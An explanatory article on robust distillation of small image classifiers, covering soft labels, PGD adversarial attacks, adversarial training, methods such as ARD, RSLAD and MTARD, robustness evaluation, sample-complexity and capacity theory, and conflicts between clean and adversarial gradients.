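# Unequal learning from clean and adversarial examples in robust distillation

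## How is a student trained on clean and adversarial examples at once?

Robust distillation trains small image classifiers to keep working when someone tampers with their input. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and truck. A change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can turn its correct answer into a wrong one. Special training can make large networks fairly resistant to such changes, but it is less effective for networks small enough to suit a phone. In robust distillation, a small network, the student, therefore learns to match the output probabilities of an already trained and usually larger network, the teacher. It learns to do this on both ordinary images, called clean examples, and images altered to fool the student, called adversarial examples.

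The student has two skills to learn, and it may learn one much better than the other. Whether it does depends on the loss, the number that training minimizes. This loss combines two older techniques, distillation and adversarial training.

### Distillation

Ordinary training gives a network only the correct class of each image. For a picture of a cat, this "hard label" puts probability 1 on cat and 0 on everything else. A trained network's output holds more information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a picture of a BMW, which a network is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but still many times more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot. Distillation trains the student on these full sets of probabilities, or soft labels. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when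 trained without soft labels and 74 when also trained to match a larger network's soft labels. The larger network made 67.

To produce probabilities, a network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit z, and then converts the logits with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The constant τ is the temperature, normally 1. If a teacher's logits for a photograph of a cat are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at τ = 1, and 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at τ = 2. The higher temperature keeps the classes in the same order but flattens the distribution, which gives the unlikely classes more weight in the student's training.

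Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures this flatness. It is 0.44 for the teacher's output at τ = 1 and 0.83 at τ = 2. A hard label has entropy 0, and three equal probabilities have the maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10. A confident teacher is one whose outputs have low entropy.

The mismatch between teacher and student is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher's probabilities p and a student's q,

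KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the student gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its divergence from the teacher's output at τ = 1 is 0.18. If someone alters the photograph so that the student's probabilities become 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the divergence from the teacher's original output is 1.03. Papers on robust distillation usually print the student first inside the brackets. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, so minimising one also minimises the other when the target is fixed. With a hard label, both reduce to −ln of the probability that the student assigns to the correct class.

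Raising the temperature τ shrinks the gradients from soft labels roughly as 1/τ², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label term by τ² whenever it is used with a hard-label term. Otherwise, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

### Making an adversarial example

Every attack has a bound on how much it may change an image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the bound is usually 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example strictly, as a changed version of a correctly classified image that stays within the bound and that the model assigns to a different class. Papers on training use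 the term more loosely for any image the attack returns, whether or not the model's prediction changes.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both training and testing. Despite the name, it climbs the loss:

1. Start from the clean image plus a small random shift that stays within the bound.
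2. Compute the model's loss on the current image, and the gradient of that loss with respect to every colour value. The sign of the gradient tells whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step, commonly 2/255, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Push any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
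5. Repeat from step 2, often ten times in training and twenty in testing.

A colour value of 100, for example, can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 101 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it rises to 103, 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version of this attack.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, in which θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the change to the image:

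minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which holds the attacked images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The two steps alternate batch by batch. Each update changes which alterations are most damaging, and the attack always targets the current weights, so the adversarial examples, unlike the clean ones, change during training.

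Adversarial training makes a network more robust to attack but less accurate on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%.

### The two-term loss

Robust distillation keeps the inner and outer steps and replaces some or all of the hard labels with a teacher's soft labels. Let S(x) be the student's output on a clean image x, and S(x′) its output on the adversarial image x′ made from it. In general form,

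total loss = (1 − α) × clean loss + α × adversarial loss

clean loss = KL(T₁(x) ‖ S(x))

adversarial loss = KL(T₂(x′) ‖ S(x′))

T₁ and T₂ may be the same teacher or different ones, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the adversarial term. Individual methods differ from this pattern in the target they use and in the quantity the attack maximises.

The question of whether distillation alone would pass on a teacher's robustness came before the two-term loss. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) first used a teacher that had only ordinary training, a ResNet-18, which is a mid-sized network of about 11 million weights. This teacher scored 94.75% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under 20-step PGD. Students that learned from it on clean images had similar clean accuracy and also scored 0% under attack. When the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18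 with 44.46% accuracy under attack, a ResNet-18 student reached 40.13% under attack and a MobileNetV2, about a fifth the size, reached 38.21%. Neither student was trained on adversarial images.

The same paper also trained MobileNetV2 students on adversarial images, with each kind of teacher. Together the four results separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the training images:

| ResNet-18 teacher | Student trained on clean images | Student trained on adversarial images |
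|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.53% clean, 0.0% under attack | 84.18% clean, 44.61% under attack |
| Adversarial training | 76.86% clean, 38.21% under attack | 79.47% clean, 50.22% under attack |

A student can gain robustness from either clean or adversarial images, but combining them works best and can even raise the student's robust accuracy above its teacher's 44.46%. Distillation on clean images alone is unreliable. When the teacher was a larger robust model, a WideResNet with 56.61% accuracy under attack, the MobileNetV2 student reached 21.69%. Goldblum and colleagues therefore added adversarial images to the method and called it ARD. The table compares its terms with those of two later methods, where y is the hard label and CE is cross-entropy.

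| Method | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | The attack maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD (2019) | CE(y, S(x)) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) | CE(y, S(x′)) |
| RSLAD (2021) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) |
| MTARD (2022) | KL(T₁(x) ‖ S(x)) | KL(T₂(x′) ‖ S(x′)) | CE(y, S(x′)) |

In ARD, the teacher processes only the clean image. The student is trained to match that clean output on the attacked image, which encourages it to give the same answer everywhere within the perturbation bound. The temperature τ is 30 on CIFAR-10, and the adversarial term is multiplied by τ². By default α is 1, which removes the clean term from the loss. When Goldblum and colleagues lowered α to 0.95 for a MobileNetV2 student with the WideResNet teacher, clean accuracy rose from 82.63% to 84.70%, and accuracy under attack fell from 50.42% to 46.28%. They also tried adding a clean KL term, which later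 methods adopted, and report that it raised clean accuracy slightly but cut robust accuracy sharply.

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, nevertheless built their method, RSLAD, around a term for clean examples. RSLAD uses no hard labels in the attack or in either loss, and it fixes the temperature at 1. (The paper's displayed equation has S(x) in the attack, which would leave nothing to maximise; its comparison of loss functions has S(x′).) A ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy under PGD rose quickly as the ratio of adversarial to clean weight increased to 1, then stayed around 55.9%, with its best value at 5 to 1. A clean weight of one sixth therefore did no visible harm in RSLAD, whereas with ARD, one twentieth had led to a four-point loss. The setups differ, but α alone clearly does not determine how strongly each term affects the student.

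Soft labels help robustness only if they come from a robust teacher. In RSLAD, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one lowered the ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy from 51.49% to 42.87% under AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD, and raised its clean accuracy from 83.38% to 85.02%. However, a more robust teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2025) found this with several of the strongest teachers available in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*.

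A robust teacher is mediocre on clean images, and so is a student that copies it. *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses two teachers. On CIFAR-10, the clean teacher, T₁ in the table, is a ResNet-56 with 93.18% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. The robust teacher, T₂, is a WideResNet with 84.91% accuracy on clean images and 55.30% under PGD. Unlike in ARD and RSLAD, the robust teacher processes the adversarial image, so its target changes with the attack. Zi and colleagues had tried adversarial-image targets with RSLAD's single teacher and found them worse. Using them throughout gave 49.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.49% for clean-image targets.

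With two teachers, the student has two targets that can conflict, so the choice of α becomes more delicate. MTARD adjusts the weights during training. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) introduces a successor, B-MTARD, which adds further balancing.

### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the student classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack is named. Accuracy under PGD can overstate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein attribute this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the attack has no useful direction in which to change the image.

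Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and more than ten points lower for 13. The gap is usually smaller for distilled students. The RSLAD ResNet-18, for example, scores 54.24% under 20-step PGD and 51.49% under AutoAttack.

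Weighted robust accuracy is a weighted average of clean and robust accuracy, and the MTARD experiments weight the two equally. Students with similar averages can still differ considerably on each measure. In the MTARD experiments, the ResNet-18 student trained with MTARD scored 87.36% on clean images and 50.73% under PGD, while the one trained with RSLAD scored 83.99% and 53.94%. Their averages are nearly equal, at 69.05% and 68.97%, even though the MTARD student is over three points better on clean images and the RSLAD student is over three points better under attack.

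Results also depend on when training stops. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while it is still rising on the training images, a problem called robust overfitting. In experiments by Zi and colleagues, the accuracy of a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack fell from 45.83% at its best checkpoint to 43.64% at its last, while the RSLAD student's fell only from 51.49% to 51.32%. Papers also choose the best checkpoint differently. Zi and colleagues select the one with the highest accuracy under PGD, whereas the MTARD experiments select the one with the highest weighted robust accuracy, which allows a student to trade some robustness for clean accuracy.

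## Why are adversarial examples harder for the student than clean ones?

Clean training images stay fixed, while the attack regenerates the adversarial ones at every update to target the student's current weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues balance the two losses in B-MTARD partly because adversarial examples are made to mislead the student being trained, and so are harder for the student to recognise.

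With a fixed target, the claim can be made exact. The attacker may always leave the image alone, since a change of zero lies within the bound. So for any target t,

maximum over allowed δ of loss(S(x + δ), t) ≥ loss(S(x), t)

The student's worst loss on an image can never fall below its clean loss. RSLAD fits this case, because both of its terms use the teacher's clean output as the target. (PGD only approximates the maximum, so in practice an occasional image may break the rule.)

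With two teachers, as in MTARD and B-MTARD, the inequality can fail because the clean and adversarial images have different targets, and the difference between the targets can outweigh the difference between the images. If an untrained student gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, its KL divergence from a teacher's output is ln 10 minus the entropy of that output, so a more confident teacher produces a larger loss. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues measured this quantity in the last epoch of training and found 2.25 for the clean teacher and 1.34 for the robust one. With those teachers, an untrained student would start with a much higher clean loss than adversarial loss, even though the attacked images are no easier to classify. One therefore cannot tell from the raw losses of a two-teacher method which kind of example is harder.

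### A linear example

A linear classifier with 101 features shows how an attack makes an example harder, and why the best response to the attack reduces performance on clean examples. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The margin is this sum, with its sign flipped if the correct label is −1, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, is ln(1 + exp(−margin)).

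Suppose the correct label is +1. One strong feature has value 1 and weight 1, and each of a hundred weak features has value 0.05 and weight 0.1. The clean margin is 1 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.5. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.1 lowers them all by that amount, which reduces the margin by 0.1 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 1.1, to 0.4. The strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.9, but the weak features fall from 0.05 to −0.05 and now indicate the wrong class.

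| Weight on each weak feature | Clean margin | Clean loss | Attacked margin | Attacked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | −0.6 | 1.038 |

Dropping the weak features (the second row) raises the clean loss and lowers the attacked loss. A feature with a positive weight adds to the clean margin when its value is above zero, but to the attacked margin only when its value is above the bound. The gradient of the clean loss therefore pushes the weak weights up while that of the attacked loss pushes them down, a conflict discussed in the next section.

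The third row shows why the adversarial examples have to keep changing. Suppose the student kept training on the example made against the first row's weights, in which every weak feature is −0.05. Negative weights fit that example very well, with a loss of only 0.220 at −0.1. But a new attack now raises the weak features to 0.15 instead of lowering them, and the student gets the answer wrong. Its clean loss has also risen.

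The example simplifies one from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their version, the strong feature agrees with the label only 95% of the time, and each weak feature is weakly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages enough weak features gets over 99% of clean examples right. An attacker who can change each feature by up to twice the average strength of a weak feature can reverse all the weak features, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting any classifier with a clean error of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A linear classifier trained adversarially stops using the weak features and reaches 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data would not remove the trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution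 itself.

Something similar happens with linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training put weight even on features only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to features below a certain correlation.

The theorem may not apply to photographs, because it assumes that no classifier is both very accurate and robust. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements on real datasets in which images of different classes lie much further apart than the usual attack bound. If classes are that far apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists for those images, and the difficulty is finding it with limited examples and a network of limited size.

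### Robust learning can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size. The noise on each coordinate can be much larger, with a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). With that much noise, a single coordinate gives little information about the class, but all d together are reliable. One labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier that gets 99% of clean points right. The classifier's weights are the example's coordinates multiplied by its label.

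Those weights fail under attack for the same reason as in the linear example. An attacker with bound ε reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Weights copied from one example are mostly noise, about d^(1/4) in each coordinate, so the attack reduces the margin by about ε × d^(5/4), while the clean margin is only about d. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the margin stays positive under attack once n reaches roughly ε²√d.

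Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, up to a constant factor, for bounds ε up to 1/4. They also prove that if the number of examples n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, any learning method, linear or otherwise, has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than guessing. With a fixed bound, quadrupling the number of dimensions therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed, while clean learning still needs only one. The proof shifts all inputs from the same class by the same amount and in the same direction, which makes the two classes indistinguishable to anyone who has seen only those n examples.

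The number of extra examples needed for robust learning depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1, much like a black-and-white pixel. Rounding each value back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robust learning. A fixed thresholding layer based on this idea greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Unlabelled data can also help. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that about √d extra unlabelled examples close the gap in the Gaussian model.

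Schmidt and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they trained networks on random subsets of three real image datasets. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, a wide network correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack but only 47% of the test images, although its clean test accuracy was about 87%. These experiments cannot show that the gap has the same cause as in the Gaussian model.

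*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove that, in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser's proof of this bound assumes that some classifier in the family makes no robust errors. Both results are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' because the Gaussian clouds are a special case in which clean learning needs very few examples. In the worst case, a linear classifier in d dimensions needs a number of examples proportional to d even without an attacker, which is well above the √d for robust learning on the Gaussian clouds.

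The new guarantees are also of little use for a small student. Both methods train many classifiers on random subsets of the data and take a majority vote, while a student in robust distillation is a single small network. Montasser cites an earlier proof that a learner restricted to a single classifier from the family can fail even in very simple cases. He also shows that the number of classifiers in the vote may have to grow exponentially with the complexity of the family.

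### Robust learning can need a larger network

Mądry and colleagues observed in 2017 that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Their explanation was that a decision boundary that must stay some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only has to pass between the images.

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, turned this into an account of what adversarially trained networks usually look like. Such networks do well on new clean images and on attacked training images, but badly on attacked test images. Li and Li consider N training images with D values each, in two classes, and make three assumptions:

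- All the values lie within a fixed range.
- The two classes are more than twice the attack bound apart, so a robust classifier exists.
- A network of moderate size, polynomial in D, can classify clean images almost perfectly but fails under attack.

The construction starts with the accurate but fragile network from the third assumption and changes it only near the training images. Around each training image, it adds a small patch of network that detects any input within the attack bound and returns that image's label. The resulting network is as accurate as before on new clean images. It is perfectly robust on the training images because it has memorised their surroundings, but it is still fragile everywhere else. Each patch needs roughly D weights, so the total number of weights is polynomial in D plus about N × D, ignoring logarithmic factors.

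Robustness on new images can require a far larger network. Li and Li prove that for some data distributions that satisfy all three assumptions, no network whose size is less than exponential in D is robust on new images. This extends a result by Li and colleagues, who had proved that exponential size can be necessary even when a straight boundary separates the two classes. A network trained to fit attacked images may therefore need much less capacity to memorise them than to become robust on new ones.

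The exponential bound describes a worst case, and photographs probably require a smaller network. Li and colleagues show that if the images lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with k rather than with the number of pixels. The bounds for memorisation are also loose. For CIFAR-10, N × D is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, and Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the order of its square root, about 12,000. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, which falls between these two figures, so we can't tell from the bounds whether it is large enough to memorise the whole training set.

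### How training arrives at memorisation

The size argument shows that a memorising network exists, but not that training will produce one. To show that, Li and Li analyse gradient descent in a simple model. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal, a fixed pattern whose sign gives the class, and the others contain random noise that differs between inputs. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network trained on a weighted sum of a clean loss and an adversarial loss, as in robust distillation, but with hard labels and no teacher.

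The attack may change only the signal patch, and only by weakening or strengthening the pattern. Let s be the strength of the signal, δ the attack bound, U the amount of signal the network has learned, and V the amount of a particular image's noise that it has learned. In the version that Li and Li prove in full, the network's margin is

clean: s³U + V

attacked: (s − δ)³U + V

The bound is only slightly smaller than the signal. If δ were 90% of s, the attack would cut the signal term to a thousandth of its clean value. Training then passes through three stages:

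1. The network learns the signal, at an accelerating rate, until it is strong enough to classify clean images.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops. The clean images are already correct and contribute little to the gradient, while the attacked images contain hardly any signal to learn from.
3. The loss on the attacked images is still high, and the noise is the only strong cue left in them. The network gradually memorises the noise of each training image until V is large enough to give the right answer by itself.

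At the end of training, the network makes almost no errors on new clean images or on attacked training images. The noise in a new image did not appear in training, so V is close to zero for that image, and an attack removes most of the signal. Li and Li prove that the robust test error is therefore at least about one half.

In a small simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training examples with and without attack, 98.5% on clean test examples and 17.5% on attacked ones. The attack bound equaled the signal strength, so an attacker could remove the signal completely. The theorem requires a slightly smaller bound, so the simulation is more an illustration of the three stages than a fair test of how large the robust gap should be.

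The restriction on the attack matters most when the analysis is applied to real images. In the model, noise is safe to memorise because the attacker cannot change it during training, but in a real photograph the attacker can change every pixel, including the background.

### Evidence from real networks

Real networks do need more capacity to fit attacked images. Li and Li adversarially trained a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at four widths. Accuracy on attacked training images rose from 64.19% at the narrowest width to 79.82%, 97.37% and, at ten times that width, 99.57%. On MNIST, with a large attack bound, the smaller networks gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn an accurate classifier from clean images. A network twelve times the original size reached 99.3% on attacked training images. In the widest networks, the gap between training and test accuracy under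 attack also began to shrink. The capacity limit also shows up in individual images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), ResNet-18s consistently failed on 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images under attack, and a large WideResNet consistently failed on 1,559. A later section examines these images.

Li and Li also looked for their construction's memorised patches in an adversarially trained network. Around training images, the network's loss was flat within the attack bound and changed sharply just outside it, as the construction predicts. Around CIFAR-10 test images, the loss became steeper inside the bound as training went on. These results fit memorisation well, though other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

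Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often a model misclassified them during training, then trained new models on only the easiest or only the hardest 10,000. The table gives the new models' test accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, under attack |
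|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The two sets are almost equally useful for ordinary training, but adversarial training on the hard set gives accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The images and labels are the same in both cases, so the attack must account for the difference.

The linear example suggests why an attack raises the loss more on hard images. The attack lowers every margin by 1.1. An easy image's margin falls from 3 to 1.9, which raises its loss by 0.09. A hard image's margin falls from 0.5 to −0.6, which raises its loss by 0.56. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for the size of the gradient in a linear classifier. They also measured the same pattern in networks on CIFAR-10, where errors on hard images rose sharply as the attack bound grew, while errors on easy images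 hardly changed.

The networks also seem to have memorised the hard images. An adversarially trained network could reach 100% accuracy under attack on the hardest 5,000 images if they were in its training set, but had 0% if they were not. Removing the hardest 10,000 images from the full training set raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%.

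Robust overfitting may have causes other than memorised noise. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to the loss of features that several classes share. On this account, a network at its most robust relies on many shared features, and later drops them for class-specific ones that lower the training loss further. Li and Li's two-class model cannot test this, because a feature common to both classes would not help to tell them apart. Both accounts may well be partly right. The shared-feature account has a more obvious link to distillation, because a teacher's soft labels give some probability to related classes. The 2025 paper's experiments indicate that such labels help a network to keep its shared features.

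## How does the difficulty gap become unequal learning?

The clean and adversarial losses both depend on all of the student's parameters (its adjustable weights), so a training step that lowers the clean loss also changes the adversarial loss, for better or worse. The difficulty gap affects the sizes and directions of the two losses' gradients, which determine how each step changes each loss.

### How one step changes both losses

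Write g_c for the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the parameters, and g_a for the gradient of the adversarial loss. If the clean loss has weight w and the adversarial loss 1 − w, a step with learning rate η moves the parameters by

−η × [w g_c + (1 − w) g_a]

To first order, a loss changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

change in clean loss ≈ −η × [w |g_c|² + (1 − w) g_c·g_a]

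change in adversarial loss ≈ −η × [(1 − w) |g_a|² + w g_c·g_a]

The squared length in each line comes from the loss's own gradient and always lowers the loss. The inner product g_c·g_a is the side effect of the other gradient. It equals |g_c| |g_a| cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients, so the other gradient lowers the loss when φ is below 90° and raises it when φ is above 90°. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when cos φ is negative.

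Suppose a student has two parameters, with clean gradient (3, 0) and adversarial gradient (−1, 1). The gradients have an inner product of −3 and an angle of 135° between them. The table gives the changes in units of the learning rate.

| Clean weight w | Combined gradient | Clean loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | falls by 3 | rises by 0.5 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.7) | falls by 0.6 | falls by 0.5 |
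| 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.8) | rises by 0.6 | falls by 1 |

With equal weights, training still lowers the total loss as designed, by 1.25 units, but the student gets worse on attacked images. The clean loss falls only if w is above 0.25 and the adversarial loss only if w is below 0.4, so both fall only when w is between those values.

More generally, two conflicting losses both fall only if the ratio of w|g_c| to (1 − w)|g_a| is between |cos φ| and 1/|cos φ|. In the example, this range is 0.71 to 1.41. Equal weights give a ratio of 2.12, which is outside the range, because the clean gradient is more than twice as long as the adversarial one. The range narrows as the angle between the gradients widens, and at 180° no choice of weights can lower both losses.

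Learning can be unequal even when the clean and adversarial gradients do not conflict. If the adversarial gradient were (0, 1), at right angles to the clean one, weighting the two losses equally would lower the clean loss by 4.5 units and the adversarial loss by only 0.5.

The formula for the adversarial loss treats the attacked images as fixed, although the next attack will change them. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) justifies this in the usual way with Danskin's theorem, which states that the gradient of a worst-case loss is the gradient at the worst case. The theorem requires the attack to maximise the same loss that training minimises. RSLAD roughly meets that condition, but MTARD and B-MTARD do not, because their attack maximises cross-entropy with the hard label. For those two methods, the formula describes only the loss on the current attacked images.

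### Which loss has the longer gradient?

A large loss often has a long gradient, so the harder loss is not necessarily the one that training neglects. For the KL divergence at temperature 1, the gradient with respect to the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, so a larger mismatch usually produces a longer gradient, at least at the output. In the linear example of the previous section, the adversarial gradient is about twice as long as the clean one at the first row's weights. The two gradients are 56° apart, even though they have opposite signs on every weak feature.

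A confident clean teacher has the opposite effect, because it increases both the initial clean loss and the length of the clean gradient. If a teacher gives the correct one of ten classes a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, the gradient with respect to an untrained student's logits has length 0.94. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.8, the length is 0.74. The clean and robust teachers in B-MTARD have roughly these confidence levels, so the clean teacher probably has more influence on the student at the start of training. Averaging over a batch also partly cancels the gradients of different images. If the parameter gradients of attacked images point in very different directions, their average can be short even when the adversarial loss is high.

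The difficulty gap alone does not determine which skill falls behind. Zhao and colleagues write that the clean and robust teachers push the student in opposite directions, and that the student may overfit the skill that is easier to learn. They base this on the known trade-off between accuracy and robustness. No reweighting could help if the directions were exactly opposite, so their remedy of adjusting the weights can work only if the conflict is less than total.

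### When conflict does damage

Conflicting gradients do not always harm training. Yu and colleagues point out that following the average gradient is still the right way to lower the average loss. They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss has high curvature. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), a step along the average gradient can also make an individual task worse if the conflict is large.

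The first-order formulas approximate the loss as a straight line, but the actual loss curves upwards. In a steep valley, a training step therefore lowers the dominant loss by less than the formulas predict and raises the other loss by more. Training can then stall, because each step undoes progress on one task for little gain on the other.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, gradient surgery, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the two-parameter example, it changes the clean gradient from (3, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to the original adversarial gradient, and changes the adversarial gradient from (−1, 1) to (0, 1), which is at right angles to the original clean one. Their equally weighted average, (0.75, 1.25), now lowers both losses, the clean loss by 2.25 units and the adversarial loss by 0.5. Yu and colleagues prove that gradient surgery lowers the total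 loss at least as much as an ordinary step if all three conditions are strong enough and the step is large enough.

### Measuring conflict in adversarial training

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to clean and adversarial losses. They studied adversarial training with hard labels, not distillation. Their measure of conflict is

μ = |g_c| |g_a| (1 − cos φ)

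In the two-parameter example, μ is 7.24. The measure depends on both the angle between the gradients and their lengths, so it also falls as the losses converge. It can be large even without conflict in the stricter sense. If the gradients in the example kept their lengths but were at right angles, μ would still be 4.24, although neither gradient would harm the other loss.

Xue and colleagues prove an upper limit on μ that grows with the square of the attack bound. A little algebra turns the definition into

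μ = ½ × [|g_a − g_c|² − (|g_a| − |g_c|)²]

so μ is at most half the squared distance between the gradients. When the attack changes an image slightly, the gradient changes roughly in proportion, and doubling the attack bound can double that distance and quadruple μ. For an attack that may change each of d colour values by δ, the paper gives a limit proportional to d²δ². A limit proportional to dδ² already follows from the same argument, because d squared changes of at most δ² each add up to at most dδ².

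An experiment with MNIST ones and twos followed this pattern. Xue and colleagues used a linear classifier because the worst attack on such a model has an exact formula, and they weighted the two losses equally. As they raised the bound from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost quadratically, and both clean and adversarial accuracy fell. This does not show that the conflict caused the fall, since a larger bound makes the task harder anyway. They also measured μ while training ResNets on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, but there they varied the network and the type of attack instead of the bound.

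Their correction, CA-AT, sets a target γ for the cosine between the update and the clean gradient. If the adversarial gradient's cosine with the clean gradient is at or below γ, CA-AT adds enough of the clean gradient to reach the target. If the cosine is above γ, CA-AT drops the adversarial gradient and uses only the clean one. The correction puts clean accuracy first, as Xue and colleagues intend. In the two-parameter example with γ = 0.8, the update is (1.33, 1), which lowers the clean loss by 4 units but raises the adversarial loss by 0.33. At this γ, the update raises the adversarial loss whenever the two gradients are more than about 127° apart.

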